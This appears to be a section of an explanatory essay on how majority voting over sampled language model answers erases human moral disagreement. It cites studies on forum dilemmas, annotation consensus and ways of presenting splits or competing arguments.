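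The majority's verdict also leaves out how divided people were. To measure how closely models match that division, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 51,776 judgments by forum users on 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgments, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the users' share. If 60% of the users' verdicts and all of the model's were "acceptable", the gap was 40 percentage points.

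The average gap from the human split was about 25 points for OpenAI's models. The models came close to the human split when nearly all users agreed. When users were almost evenly divided, the gap for OpenAI's models rose to about 34 points, and even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

The dilemmas were spread almost evenly over five bands of consensus, from 50–60% to 90–100%. A rule that always reported an even split would miss the human result by about 5 points in the most divided band and 45 in the least divided, or about 25 on average. A rule that gave the majority's verdict every time would also miss by about 25 on average, with a miss of about 45 in the most divided band and 5 in the least divided. By this measure, OpenAI's models did no better overall than either rule, and on the most divided dilemmas an even split would have been much closer to the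 human result.

Russo and colleagues tried two ways of making the samples more varied. One gave the model a different persona for each sample, with an age and gender drawn at random from those that forum users had reported. The gap was 29 points with these personas and 27 with profiles inferred from users' posting histories. The other used a council of ten models. When more than ten verdicts were needed, a randomly chosen model gave each one. The council reduced the gap to 22 points overall, but it was still about 30 on the most divided dilemmas.

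All the methods did worse at temperature zero. The gap rose from 25 to 34 points for GPT-4o-mini, from 29 to 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 22 to 29 for the council. These results give a rough idea of what a majority vote would do. The prompt asked for the verdict before the reasons, and when a model doesn't reason before answering, its verdict at temperature zero is normally the one a large vote would return.

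The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Ten values, led by autonomy, made up 81.6% of the values the models mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the ten most common values in the human comments.

Part of the gap may have come from the wording. The forum users had read the original posts, but Russo and colleagues gave the models retellings by GPT-4o-mini to prevent them from recognising the forum. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a story can change a model's verdict. The commenters on one forum also don't represent the public well.

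The samples came much closer to the human split when the prompt included values that people had cited. For each sample, Russo and colleagues drew a few values at random, in proportion to how often users had cited them on that topic, and told the model to judge by those values. The average gap fell from the council's 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. The values came from comments in the same dataset, so the method might work less well on new topics. It also requires a large collection of human opinions, which people without an answer key may not have.

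### What a vote does to minority views

Suppose that people were split 70 to 30 on a question and that a model gave each answer as often as people do. By the formula behind Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote over 25 samples would return the minority view only about 1.7% of the time, though 30% of people hold it. The table shows how often the minority view would win for other splits and numbers of samples.

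| Share holding the minority view | 1 sample | 5 samples | 25 samples | 101 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45 | 41 | 31 | 16 |
| 40% | 40 | 32 | 15 | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 16 | 2 | under 0.1 |

If a million people asked this model the question, about 300,000 would get the minority verdict from single samples, but only about 17,000 would get it from majority votes over 25 samples. No individual user would notice the difference, because each sees only one confident reply. But if many people in a society consulted the same model, they could hear much less of a view that nearly a third of its members hold.

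Single samples also represent disagreement poorly. They preserve the split in the model's answers across all users, but each user receives one verdict at random, with no hint that another sample might have contained the opposite verdict.

Some minority samples may be slips that should be discarded, but others may reflect a serious position that many thoughtful people hold. The vote count doesn't show which is which, so someone has to read the reasoning.

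Data labelling for AI systems has long had the same problem, because developers often ask several annotators whether, for example, a comment is offensive and keep only the majority's label. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on such labelling, argues that this practice silences minority perspectives on subjective questions and that the result typically reflects a Western, white and male view. A model trained on those labels would already lack some minority views, and a vote over its samples would remove more.

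Ordinary training to follow instructions may also narrow the range of answers. Ahmed and Elafifi found that a small model's answers to open-ended prompts nearly all had the same meaning, and they attribute this to instruction training rather than the model's size. Raising the temperature brought back some variety but lowered quality, and voting couldn't make up for the loss. With such a model, a minority view may not appear among the answers being voted on.

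### A verdict, a split or the arguments

Suppose a model is asked 25 times whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient, and it answers "yes" 18 times and "no" seven times. A system could answer "yes", report the 18-to-7 split, or set out the case for each side. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who try to make AI systems serve people with different values, have worked on the last two options.

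Some decisions need a single verdict, such as whether to remove a post or which policy a hospital should adopt, but the system can still use disagreement to decide which cases a person should review. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 13 models and three doctoral students classified texts from 14 political science studies using the same written rules. The models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the students, so disagreement between models helped identify ambiguous cases. Clearer rules increased agreement among the students and between students and models, which suggests that part of the disagreement came from the question rather than from anyone's judgment.

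That method relies on several models. Repeated samples from one model may be a much weaker signal, because GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96% of the forum posts, including many that people would argue about.

Reporting the split is more informative than a bare "yes", but readers could easily mistake it for an opinion poll. The 18-to-7 count describes only one model with one prompt, and does so imprecisely. If the true probability of a "yes" is 70%, the share of "yes" answers in 25 samples has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The split also changes with the temperature, and no temperature setting gives the correct figure for how much support the verdict deserves.

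If users want to know how people are divided, it makes more sense to ask the model to predict the division directly. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B predict how human annotators' labels were distributed on four contested tasks, such as rating how sarcastic a reply was, and averaged the predictions from repeated samples instead of taking a vote. On all four tasks, the average was 8% to 9% closer to the real distribution than a single prediction. The annotators' labels provide an answer key here, and averaging keeps the minority's share in the result.

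A vote helped less when the model had to predict what each individual annotator would say. On a test of irony, it lowered the error rate from 43% to 40%. Even with the vote, the model did worse than always guessing each annotator's most frequent label, which had an error rate of 30%.

Some human data may be needed anyway, because models represent some groups better than others. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) estimate how judgments of politeness and offensiveness are distributed across demographic groups. They combine model labels with a few human ones, and collect more of the human labels from the groups whose judgments the model predicts worst. This gave better estimates for those groups than spreading the human labels evenly. The same approach could show how different groups of patients or doctors view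 a lie, which can't be learned by counting a model's own samples.

An answer that gives the positions and the reasons for them suits a person who still has to decide. Russo and colleagues suggest an "Overton-style" answer, which combines several moral perspectives in one reply and is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. They point out that users often receive only one reply, so they don't benefit from variety among samples they never see. For the dying patient, such an answer might explain that a lie could spare her distress in her last days but could also take away her chance to say goodbye or settle her affairs. The family could then check which of these applies to her, which they couldn't do if the answer were only "yes" or "18 to 7".

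Samples can supply material for such an answer, but a model that keeps returning to autonomy and care may omit other considerations however many samples it produces. The reasons it gives may also fail to explain its verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models' explanations changed along with their verdicts when only the presentation changed, and they regard the explanations as justifications of a verdict rather than evidence of how the model reached it. An argument written after the verdict can still be worth reading, but the reader has to judge it on its merits.

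A list of positions can also create a false balance. If 97% of people condemn an action, a reply with one paragraph for each side makes the question look open. Adding the share of people who hold each view would help, if it comes from a survey of a named group and not from the model's samples. Somebody still has to decide which positions are reasonable enough to include, and can't do that by counting votes.
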